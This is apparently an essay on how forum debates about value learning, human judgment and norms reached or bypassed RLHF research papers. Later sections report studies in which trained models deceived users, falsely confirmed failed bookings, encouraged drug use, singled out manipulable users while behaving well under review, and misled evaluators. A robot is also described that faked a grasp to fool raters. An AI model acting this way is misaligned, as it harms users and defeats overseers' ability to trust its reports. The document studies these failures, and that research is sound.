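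Leike and colleagues object that the framework replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying the robot's initial guesses. They also point out that in an efficient solution, the user might send the robot her reward function in code, and both would then run ordinary reinforcement learning. But a user who could state her own reward function wouldn't need the framework. Leike and colleagues accept its main lesson, that the difficulty is in communicating what the user wants.

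None of this is about deference. They cite the off-switch game only in a list of things that can go wrong, so the argument is graded "cited in passing". Elsewhere they suggest that an agent could hand over to a person or act more cautiously when its reward model is uncertain. They present this as a research direction, explaining that reliable caution in unfamiliar situations would need better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide, which is a good reason to leave it out of a system.

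Another good reason was that a model that writes one summary has no opportunity to resist anybody. The later assistants did defer in a weaker sense. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant to ask follow-up questions when a request lacks detail, and raters can reward it for doing so. A model trained this way asks because it has learned that people like it in certain situations, not because it is unsure of its objective, and it may stop asking if raters get impatient.

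### When the user's judgment fails

The off-switch game gets harder when the human makes mistakes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, thought the forums had paid too little attention to how badly human judgment could fail. He argued that people's values developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and that an AI system that gives people what they ask for could quickly change those circumstances. No one knows whether their judgments would still be good after such a change. He compared this with the way machine learning models fail on unfamiliar inputs. The wiki page *Human safety problem* reproduces his suggestion that we think of a person as "a really badly designed AI", safe only in the sense of having passed some tests on familiar inputs.

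Dai separated accidental harm from deliberate attacks in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. An AI system trying to help might offer people irresistible entertainment or persuasive but wrong moral arguments. By searching for whatever people like most, it would in effect search for inputs on which their values fail. Other systems, or people using them, might search for such inputs on purpose.

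Search makes this worse. Suppose a user can judge ordinary plans accurately, and the best of them is worth 5. There are also a thousand strange plans, worth 0 on average. She can't judge these, and her ratings of them are random numbers with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of these ratings will be about 9.7, so a system that picks the plan she rates highest will pick a strange one, worth 0 on average. A better reward model wouldn't help, because it would still predict her rating of 9.7. Asking her again wouldn't help either if she repeats the error.

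Vika (2018) announced the 2018 research plan on the forums in *New safety research agenda*. Dai soon asked in the comments whether DeepMind's safety team thought it was safe to assume that the human user is safe. He had expected the paper's passage on reward hacking to discuss this problem, but found no mention of it. Leike called it "an obviously important problem". He wrote that a person in the loop has to have sound judgment, or at least notice when it has become unreliable and get help. He said that DeepMind was thinking about this, but that it was out of scope for a paper about aligning one agent with one user, which he considered the hardest technical part.

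Dai wasn't satisfied with this division. He asked Leike to imagine that the user is an AI system whose utility function gives sensible answers in a small region and random ones, or "I don't know", everywhere else. A simple definition of alignment implies that an agent is aligned with this user if it maximises that function, even if it ends up far outside the region. Few people would accept that. So, in his view, one can't define alignment with a single user without saying how the user's judgment might fail. He thought researchers could reasonably start with the easier problem of a user assumed to be safe, as long as they say so and don't make alignment sound easier than it is.

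Dai is more convincing about the definition, and Leike is more convincing about what to work on first, because a researcher can learn a lot from the easier problem without a definition that covers every case. But the clarification Dai wanted exists only in a comment thread. The authors openly set this argument aside on the forum, but not in the paper.

Leike and colleagues made part of the argument about manipulation. They listed the feedback itself among the things an agent might tamper with, and their question about persuasive debaters raised a similar worry. In the 2021 WebGPT paper, about a model that answers questions by searching the web, Nakano and colleagues warned that a capable enough model would choose sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence. The argument about deliberate or learned manipulation therefore gets the grade "present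 without citation". Neither paper contains the claim that ordinary judgment fails in a changed world.

Until about 2021, one could reply that the systems were too weak to change anyone's circumstances. That is mostly right, though even the early systems could mislead a rater. In a blog post about the 2017 work, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding visual markers that made depth easier to judge, but no comparable marker exists for a persuasive but false argument.

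### What people would want on reflection

If people's present judgments are unreliable, a machine could aim at better ones. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the machine would act on what people would want if they were better informed and more like the people they wish they were, and only where those improved wishes agree. One argument for this is that moral values change. A machine that faithfully served the values of ancient Athens would have preserved slavery, and we have little reason to think our own values are free of comparable mistakes.

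Leike and colleagues cite the proposal once, as background, so it is graded "cited in passing". A loosely similar idea appears in their discussion of models that imitate an expert's reasoning. They suggest improving such a model by making the reasoning "more coherent under reflection", which means finding and resolving inconsistencies. They don't connect this with Yudkowsky, and their aim is better reasoning on a task, not a better account of what anyone values.

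Resolving inconsistencies is also less straightforward than it sounds. The woman who paid three cents to get her own apple back has three preferences that can't all stand, and she can repair the set by reversing any one of them:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Cherries over apples | Apples, bananas, cherries |
| Apples over bananas | Bananas, cherries, apples |
| Bananas over cherries | Cherries, apples, bananas |

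Suppose someone's preferences among three fruits form a cycle, with each fruit preferred to one of the others. Reflection doesn't tell her which preference to give up unless she already has some idea of how she ought to reflect. Two people could start with the same preferences and end up with different values, and on moral questions the differences could be enormous.

Forum writers disagreed about whether reflection is safe. Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter argued that reflection can lead people almost anywhere and that low-level instincts are the real check. He gave the example of someone whose grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people has to die to bring about a golden age, but who feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

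The papers assume that the target is what a user intends or a rater prefers at the time, rather than what that person would want after more reflection. In the 2017 experiments, this meant an answer given after three to five seconds. More reflection would add nothing when judging whether a robot has done a backflip, and nobody knew how to compute an extrapolated volition. Assisted judging moves some way towards reflection, but it only helps a rater understand the work she is judging and does not change her values.

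### Norms instead of values

In a January 2019 essay called *Following human norms*, Shah suggested a way to avoid having to learn anyone's full values. He divided the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He thought ordinary AI research would keep making progress on the first and that catastrophes come mainly from failures of the second. People already rely on unwritten rules about what not to do, so someone who hires a cleaner doesn't tell him not to smash the vases. An AI system that could infer and follow these rules might avoid disaster without knowing what its user ultimately wants.

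Norms have a clear advantage as a target because they let people with different values live together. Their obvious weakness is that they developed for beings of roughly equal power, and there may be no norm against an action that nobody has ever been able to take.

The counterpart in the 2018 research plan is a short passage on side-constraints. Leike and colleagues propose that an agent could learn, alongside its reward, that certain actions are forbidden. Blocking an action can work better than punishing it, because a large enough reward can outweigh a punishment. If an agent loses 100 points for lying to a customer but gains 150 for closing the sale, it will lie to close the sale, whereas blocking the lie prevents this however large the reward. Leike and colleagues add that the user would also have to know which actions could lead to something unacceptable, and might need help from other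 agents.

This captures the "what not to do" half of Shah's proposal but leaves out the social half, since the constraints come from one user rather than from how a community behaves. The paper surveys six rival approaches, none of which involves norms, and gives no reason for the omission beyond a general remark that the list isn't complete. Shah's essay appeared two months too late to be cited, but it drew on a paper that Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield released in spring 2018, which compared an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract that relies on unwritten rules. Ziegler and colleagues published after the essay, but their model only had to continue stories in a cheerful tone and summarise articles.

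By 2022, researchers had brought something like norms into the method by writing them down. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats, and asked raters whether an answer broke a particular one. In Anthropic's December 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of written principles. Shah had hoped a machine could instead work out such rules by observing people. Writing them down was the sensible choice for a chatbot, because people can see what is on the list and 23 rules are easy to check.

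Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to having been silently dropped, at least in its claim that a machine could learn the norms for itself. But there is no evidence that the researchers ever took it up, so "dropped" may be too strong.

### What returned between 2024 and 2026

Norms have returned as an alternative to preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Reward uncertainty has also returned, in a harder setting than the off-switch game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house they had in mind. The assistant had to plan without knowing which of more than 10^400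 possible goals was correct. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and it reduced the number of actions that human players needed. A Minecraft house is a very simple goal, but the result weakens the usual objection that nobody could compute solutions to games with uncertain rewards at scale.

Dai's concerns have received the most attention. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what an AI system should aim for if its actions change what people want. Suppose a woman values an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of scrolling through videos at 4, and a recommendation system can turn her into someone who values scrolling at 12. The change leaves her worse off by her original values, which rate her evenings at 4 instead of 10, but better off by her new ones. A system trained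 on her final ratings will learn to change her. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of the right objective and found that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. A reflective ideal like Yudkowsky's would fit under one of the eight, which judges everything by a single privileged version of the person's values.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people to get good ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had one language model play the users and rate the conversations, and trained another on those ratings. The trained model gave therapy-style support, booked travel, advised users on actions they were considering, and answered political questions. It reliably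 learned to manipulate and deceive. It told users that bookings had succeeded when they had failed, and encouraged a recovering drug user to take a small dose of methamphetamine.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. This makes the problem hard to detect, because someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Adding safety training and having other models filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

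The study can't show how many real people would reward manipulation, because the users were simulated and the researchers decided which of them would. It does show that training on ratings finds such a weakness if it exists, even when it is rare. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave participants a few minutes to check either a model's answers to questions about a long text or programs it had written. RLHF made the model better at convincing the participants but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs. The participants were short of time, as most raters are, rather than in a strange new world of the kind Dai described.

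## How ideas passed between the forums and the papers

A forum argument could get into an RLHF paper without a citation. The same person might write for both, someone might raise the argument while reading a draft, or a researcher who didn't follow the forums might read about it in a digest. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

### People who wrote for both

Several authors of the sampled papers also wrote on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. These are some of the clearest cases.

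| Person | Sampled papers | Writing on the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Five, from 2017 to 2022 | Essays on goal inference, narrow value learning and amplification |
| Jan Leike | Six, from 2017 to 2022 | Mostly comments, including his replies to Dai |
| John Schulman | Three, from 2021 and 2022 | A 2021 post on common objections to alignment research |
| William Saunders | Two, from 2021 and 2022 | Posts explaining amplification, from 2018 and 2019 |
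| Leo Gao | One, from 2022 | Posts on reward maximisation and related problems |

Christiano was the only contributor to the 2018 series who co-wrote any of the fourteen papers; Armstrong, Shah, Steinhardt and Evans wrote none. Shared authorship could therefore bring the arguments about whether a machine can learn values into the papers only if he chose to include them, and he had many co-authors. He did not co-write the 2018 research plan, where those arguments would have fitted best.

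For other forum subjects, more people linked the forums and the papers. Saunders wrote about amplification several years before he led the experiment on critiques. Gao and Schulman wrote the 2022 paper on over-optimisation with Jacob Hilton, and it applies a forum argument to its own method more thoroughly than anything else in the sample. This doesn't prove that either experiment began as a forum idea, but these authors clearly didn't need citations to learn of the arguments.

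### Comments on drafts

The best evidence of private exchange is in the acknowledgments of the 2018 research plan, where Leike and colleagues thank 38 people by name for detailed feedback. Christiano is listed first, and the list also includes Evans, Victoria Krakovna, who announced the plan on the forums as Vika, and Ramana Kumar, who later wrote a forum post with her on Goodhart's law. Richard Ngo, who was summarising papers for Shah's newsletter that autumn, is thanked too. So are Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, who all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote about the long-term future of AI or humanity.

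The acknowledgements don't name Armstrong, Shah, Dai or Yudkowsky. They do include thanks to unnamed people at the Future of Humanity Institute for discussions, and Armstrong may be one of them. He and Mindermann had thanked Leike in their own paper, so Leike, at least, had given them comments.

Some of these people had also done research together. In 2016 Leike wrote a paper with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who had both worked at MIRI, on agents that must reason about each other without ruling out in advance how the others actually behave. That year he and David Krueger, the plan's second author, also wrote a workshop paper with Evans and John Salvatier on agents that are penalized for observing their reward. The plan cites both papers.

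Acknowledgments name the people who commented but don't include their comments. We therefore can't tell from the published text whether any of the 38 asked if Armstrong's impossibility result also applies to reward modelling.

### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* was a more public route. Issue #31 came out on 5 November 2018, two weeks before the date on the research plan. It summarised the first three essays on ambitious value learning in a paragraph each. The paragraph on Armstrong includes the formula and three of the bad planner-reward pairs, so a researcher could have learned the core of the impossibility result in about a minute.

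Shah also used his opinion notes to translate forum ideas into machine learning terms. One forum essay in the same issue described agents that need models of the world at several levels of detail, and he compared this to hierarchical reinforcement learning. He connected another difficulty, in which none of an agent's hypotheses is true, to model mis-specification, and said it was one of the problems that confused him most.

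The issue gave less space to ideas from machine learning on this subject. Under the heading "Learning human intent", it lists four new papers, three by title alone and one with a pointer to a different newsletter. A forum reader that week learned far more about the forum's own arguments than about new methods for the same problem, though one issue isn't enough to tell whether this was typical.

The issue also suggests how small this community was. Ngo summarised a discussion in which Krakovna and Leike rated how much the machine learning approach to safety relied on various assumptions. He also recommended an interview with Daniel Ziegler, then at OpenAI, and Catherine Olsson of Google Brain. They advised newcomers to reimplement important papers and learn whatever skills a specific problem required, rather than begin with broad theory. Ten months later Ziegler was first author of the 2019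 language model paper, which cites no forum posts. The lack of forum citations is consistent with that advice, though career advice is weak evidence about how someone chooses references.

### How forum writers received the papers

Forum writers responded to the 2018 research plan within weeks. Dai asked about the user's judgment, and Shah used the plan's existence proof. Both responded seriously to the plan's reasoning, but neither tested a value learning argument against results, because the plan reported no new experiments.

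The experimental papers' results could hardly have contradicted the forum's main arguments. Armstrong's theorem is compatible with a robot that learns a perfect backflip, since the researchers supplied the assumptions that the theorem requires. Christiano had already said that simple models of human error were good enough in narrow domains, so success at Atari games didn't count against either argument. A better test would have been a task on which careful raters agree with each other but are wrong. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this by accident when their raters preferred copied sentences.

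The papers that did test forum arguments were mostly by people who also took part in the forums, such as Shah's paper on learning biases and Gao's on over-optimisation.

By the time ChatGPT made RLHF famous, forum writers were often discussing strategy instead, as in the comments on Christiano's retrospective. In another thread, a reader asked whether safety researchers should leave RLHF to companies, which would develop it anyway, and work on more neglected methods. Someone replied that this was a sensible rule of thumb, but that people had made a lot of progress. A decade earlier, the reply said, they had despaired of hard-coding human values into a reward function, and now they expected companies to use something like RLHF by default.

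RLHF removes the need to write values down by hand, so I think this reply is right about that old worry, but it gives RLHF too much credit on the others. Armstrong and Christiano had already given up on writing values down, and their arguments are about what goes wrong when a machine learns them from people.

### Turning posts into papers

Some forum ideas reached the papers because someone turned them into academic publications. Armstrong is the clearest example. Leike and colleagues cite five works that he wrote or co-wrote, on interrupting agents safely, corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction), limiting an agent's impact, selecting values, and the impossibility of inferring preferences from behaviour alone. All five are academic papers, although he was also posting on LessWrong throughout this period.

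Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law became a paper because David Manheim pushed for it. Manheim guessed that the original post had taken well under 300 hours of direct work, on top of a lot of earlier thinking. Extending, typesetting and polishing it took several people about a hundred more hours in total. Manheim also added material on points where he disagreed with the post. By August 2022 other authors had cited the paper about 57 times, including seven times in its first year. Gao and colleagues cited it in October 2022.

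He gave these figures in a forum discussion about whether alignment posts belonged on arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers publish their preprints. Those in favour pointed out that papers on arXiv appear in academic searches, collect citations that attract more readers, and establish who had an idea first. Participants suggested candidates including reports on AI timelines and power-seeking AI, but no essays from the 2018 series.

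The exchange also showed how tedious it could be to turn a post into a paper. One author logged 89 hours converting a post about research priorities, and Manheim thought he had added another 20 to 60. He thought the extra writing and references improved the work, but the hours spent on margins and diagrams did not. arXiv's moderators rejected a well-regarded analysis of how small neural networks suddenly learn to generalise, first as a printed web page and again after it was typeset as an academic paper. Another commenter doubted that conversion was necessary, arguing that anyone who searched for an AI safety topic would find the forums first.

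In March 2023 one of Leike's co-authors on the research plan was more critical. He described talking to researchers outside universities who saw no need to write papers, because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He concluded, half-seriously, that funders should insist on work that outsiders could read. He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing keeps competitors away.

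The replies were divided. One independent researcher argued that preparing conference papers could cut the time some people spent on useful technical work by half or more. He was not persuaded that papers are easier to read than posts, and pointed out that academics have bad incentives too, such as to split one result into several papers. A former neuroscientist called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas".

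Others thought people on the forums were fooling themselves. Manheim argued that referees would quickly demolish some posts for repeating work their writers had never heard of. A commenter who had shown forum posts to machine learning researchers described two typical reactions. Some assumed that if they had never heard of the writer, journals must have had good reasons not to publish that person's work. Others couldn't connect the argument to mathematics or code well enough to tell whether it was wrong.

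Both sides have a point, partly because they are considering different drawbacks. Writing a paper takes the author's time, while most of the benefit goes to people the author may never meet. The debate came too late to have influenced most of the sampled papers, but it shows how forum writers later explained their isolation. Many of them clearly thought the form of their writing was part of the cause.

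### What machine learning researchers found compelling

A small pilot survey from the same period suggests that content mattered too. Its organisers randomly selected authors from three leading 2021 machine learning conferences and asked them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

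Steinhardt's posts on how AI systems change as they grow came first on all three measures. A talk by Vael Gates about researchers' views of AI and an essay by Sam Bowman for language researchers came next, followed by pieces by Schulman and Stuart Russell. The researchers were least keen on an essay by Ajeya Cotra about why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith on the risk from power-seeking AI. In their written answers, they often asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and too much emphasis on existential risk.

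The ranking is only a rough guide. If individual ratings vary by about 1.5 points, an average from 28 people is uncertain by about 0.3 points, so small differences between neighbouring texts aren't reliable. Everyone read the material in the same order, which may have affected the later ratings. People who agree to spend hours on safety material are probably more patient with it than their colleagues. As one reader noted, the best-liked pieces were also less direct about catastrophe, so the survey can't separate a preference for technical writing from a preference for milder conclusions. None of the eight was an essay on whether behaviour can reveal values.

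### Research practice in 2026

Alignment researchers now publish far more in academic form, but outsiders don't necessarily check their claims. In a pilot reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, for five research practices.

| Practice | Papers out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60–98% |
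| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 | 0–28% |

Navaie concluded from the last row that independent verification can't be common in the field. Ten papers are too few to support that conclusion, especially as he coded them alone. For the four RLHF papers, the same formula gives an interval from 0% to 49%. None of those four reported worst-case results either. He describes the pilot as indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

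The high score for limitations is also relevant to the older RLHF papers. A paragraph of caveats is now standard, and researchers can easily use it to concede a forum-style objection without investigating it. But the pilot didn't examine whose objections were conceded. Navaie wants researchers to publish hostile reviews alongside major safety claims. Forum comments can work a little like those reviews, as in Dai's exchange with Leike, except that nobody has to answer them and readers of the paper may never see them.

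### How later accounts describe the origins of RLHF

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, begin their history in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook that advised weighing good and bad outcomes by their probability. They then follow the idea of measurable preferences through Jeremy Bentham and twentieth-century decision theory, and the idea of maximising reward through psychology and control engineering. They trace the use of RLHF on language models to the 2018 research plan, and do not include the forum debate in their history.

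Lambert and colleagues raise many of the same doubts as the forum posts. They list the assumption that all preferences can be measured, and the unstated presumption that pairwise comparisons are a suitable basis for human values. They also discuss Hume's point about "is" and "ought", which Armstrong and Mindermann had used to explain their result, but they cite the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 work on choice and preference for it. The same objection can evidently reach RLHF researchers through economics, so finding it in a paper is poor evidence that it came from a forum.

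The only LessWrong post they cite is "The Waluigi Effect", from 2023, for reports that a chatbot's tone can change disturbingly within a conversation. They cite Armstrong for the 2015 workshop paper on corrigibility he wrote with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, but not for his work on inferring preferences. They observe that RLHF papers seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related, and attribute the omission mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method.

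In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a shorter history of the method in a chapter that doesn't mention the forum debate. He says the chapter is not comprehensive and concentrates on recent work that led to ChatGPT. It starts with TAMER, a 2008 system that learned from people's scores, and continues through the 2017 experiments to language models and ChatGPT. He presents the 2018 research plan as the point when reward models became a way to study alignment as well as a tool for solving tasks.

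Christiano and Lambert describe the origin of RLHF differently. In his retrospective, Christiano presents it as a step in an alignment plan he had held since 2015. For Lambert, the founding question was whether basic preference signals could guide a system through hard problems. The accounts are compatible, since a method can serve its inventor's long-term plan and also be useful to people who have never heard of that plan. Lambert also notes that the original motivation, aligning models with abstract human preferences, has diverged from the practical use of making them more helpful. His introduction still names mapping complex human values into AI systems as one of the grand problems that RLHF helps to study.

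"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", a 2023 survey by Stephen Casper, Xander Davies, Gilbert and many others, traces the method to the economic theory of revealed preference. It covers several problems that forum writers had also raised, such as evaluators who can be misled, values that are hard to represent as a reward function, and policies that exploit an imperfect reward. It groups these problems by whether they affect the feedback, the reward model or the policy, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't show who raised each one.

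None of these accounts is strong evidence that the forums had no influence, because a history based on a field's papers tends to omit influences missing from their reference lists.

### Four explanations for the missing citations

At least four things could plausibly explain why the papers cited so little of the forum debate. More than one explanation may be true, but they lead to different expectations.

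| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Citation norms discouraged informal sources | Ideas with an academic version get cited, and ideas without one don't |
| The arguments had little relevance to the experiments | An argument appears once an experiment runs into the problem |
| Shared authors saw no need to cite what they already knew | Their papers contain forum arguments without references |
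| Authors avoided speculative claims | Papers keep the mechanism and leave out the catastrophe |

Citation norms explain the form of the references quite well. Armstrong's argument and Garrabrant's taxonomy both had academic versions, and sampled papers cited those versions. Christiano's essay on goal inference had no equivalent paper, and none of the four papers in the citation count mentions it. Still, researchers seem quite willing to cite a blog post that helps them build or explain something. The 2018 plan cites a LessWrong post, and Shah's refereed 2019 paper cites the value learning essays at their blog addresses. Lambert cites plenty of blog posts, including one by Schulman on estimating KL divergence.

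This fits the explanation from relevance, which I find the most convincing of the four. Over-optimisation damaged actual training runs, and by 2022 a paper devoted to it referred to the forum taxonomy. Teaching a robot to flip didn't require a theory of extrapolated volition. Experimenters paid more attention to manipulation of users once models could hold conversations and learn from ratings. The main exception is the 2019 paper on language models. Its raters shared a mistaken idea of a good summary, which is very close to the problem in Christiano's essay. Christiano co-wrote the paper, but it doesn't cite his essay.

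Familiarity might partly explain that omission. Christiano's co-authors could have talked to him directly about human error, and he may have felt no need to cite an old essay of his own. But the same paper cites his academic papers on amplification and debate, so a full explanation also needs either a preference for academic sources or a judgment that the essay wasn't relevant.

The evidence that papers treated forum arguments briefly to avoid speculation is mixed. In the survey, machine learning researchers tended to dislike philosophical arguments and talk of existential risk, so authors had a reason to be careful. Gao and colleagues also kept the measurable part of the forum's claim and mentioned the catastrophe in only a few words. Yet they cited work by Cotra and Carlsmith, who had written or presented the two least popular items in that survey, and the 2017 paper cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.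 Caution also doesn't explain the brief treatment of Armstrong's result, which is a mathematical proof and contains no prediction about catastrophe.

Published texts can't show why an author left something out. Comparing early preprints with the conference versions would show whether forum references disappeared during review, and referee reports might show who asked for the change. Interviews could help distinguish authors who thought an argument was important but too well known to cite from those who never thought it applied. Many of the people involved still work in the field and could be asked, though they are unlikely to remember very reliably why they left out a reference in 2017.
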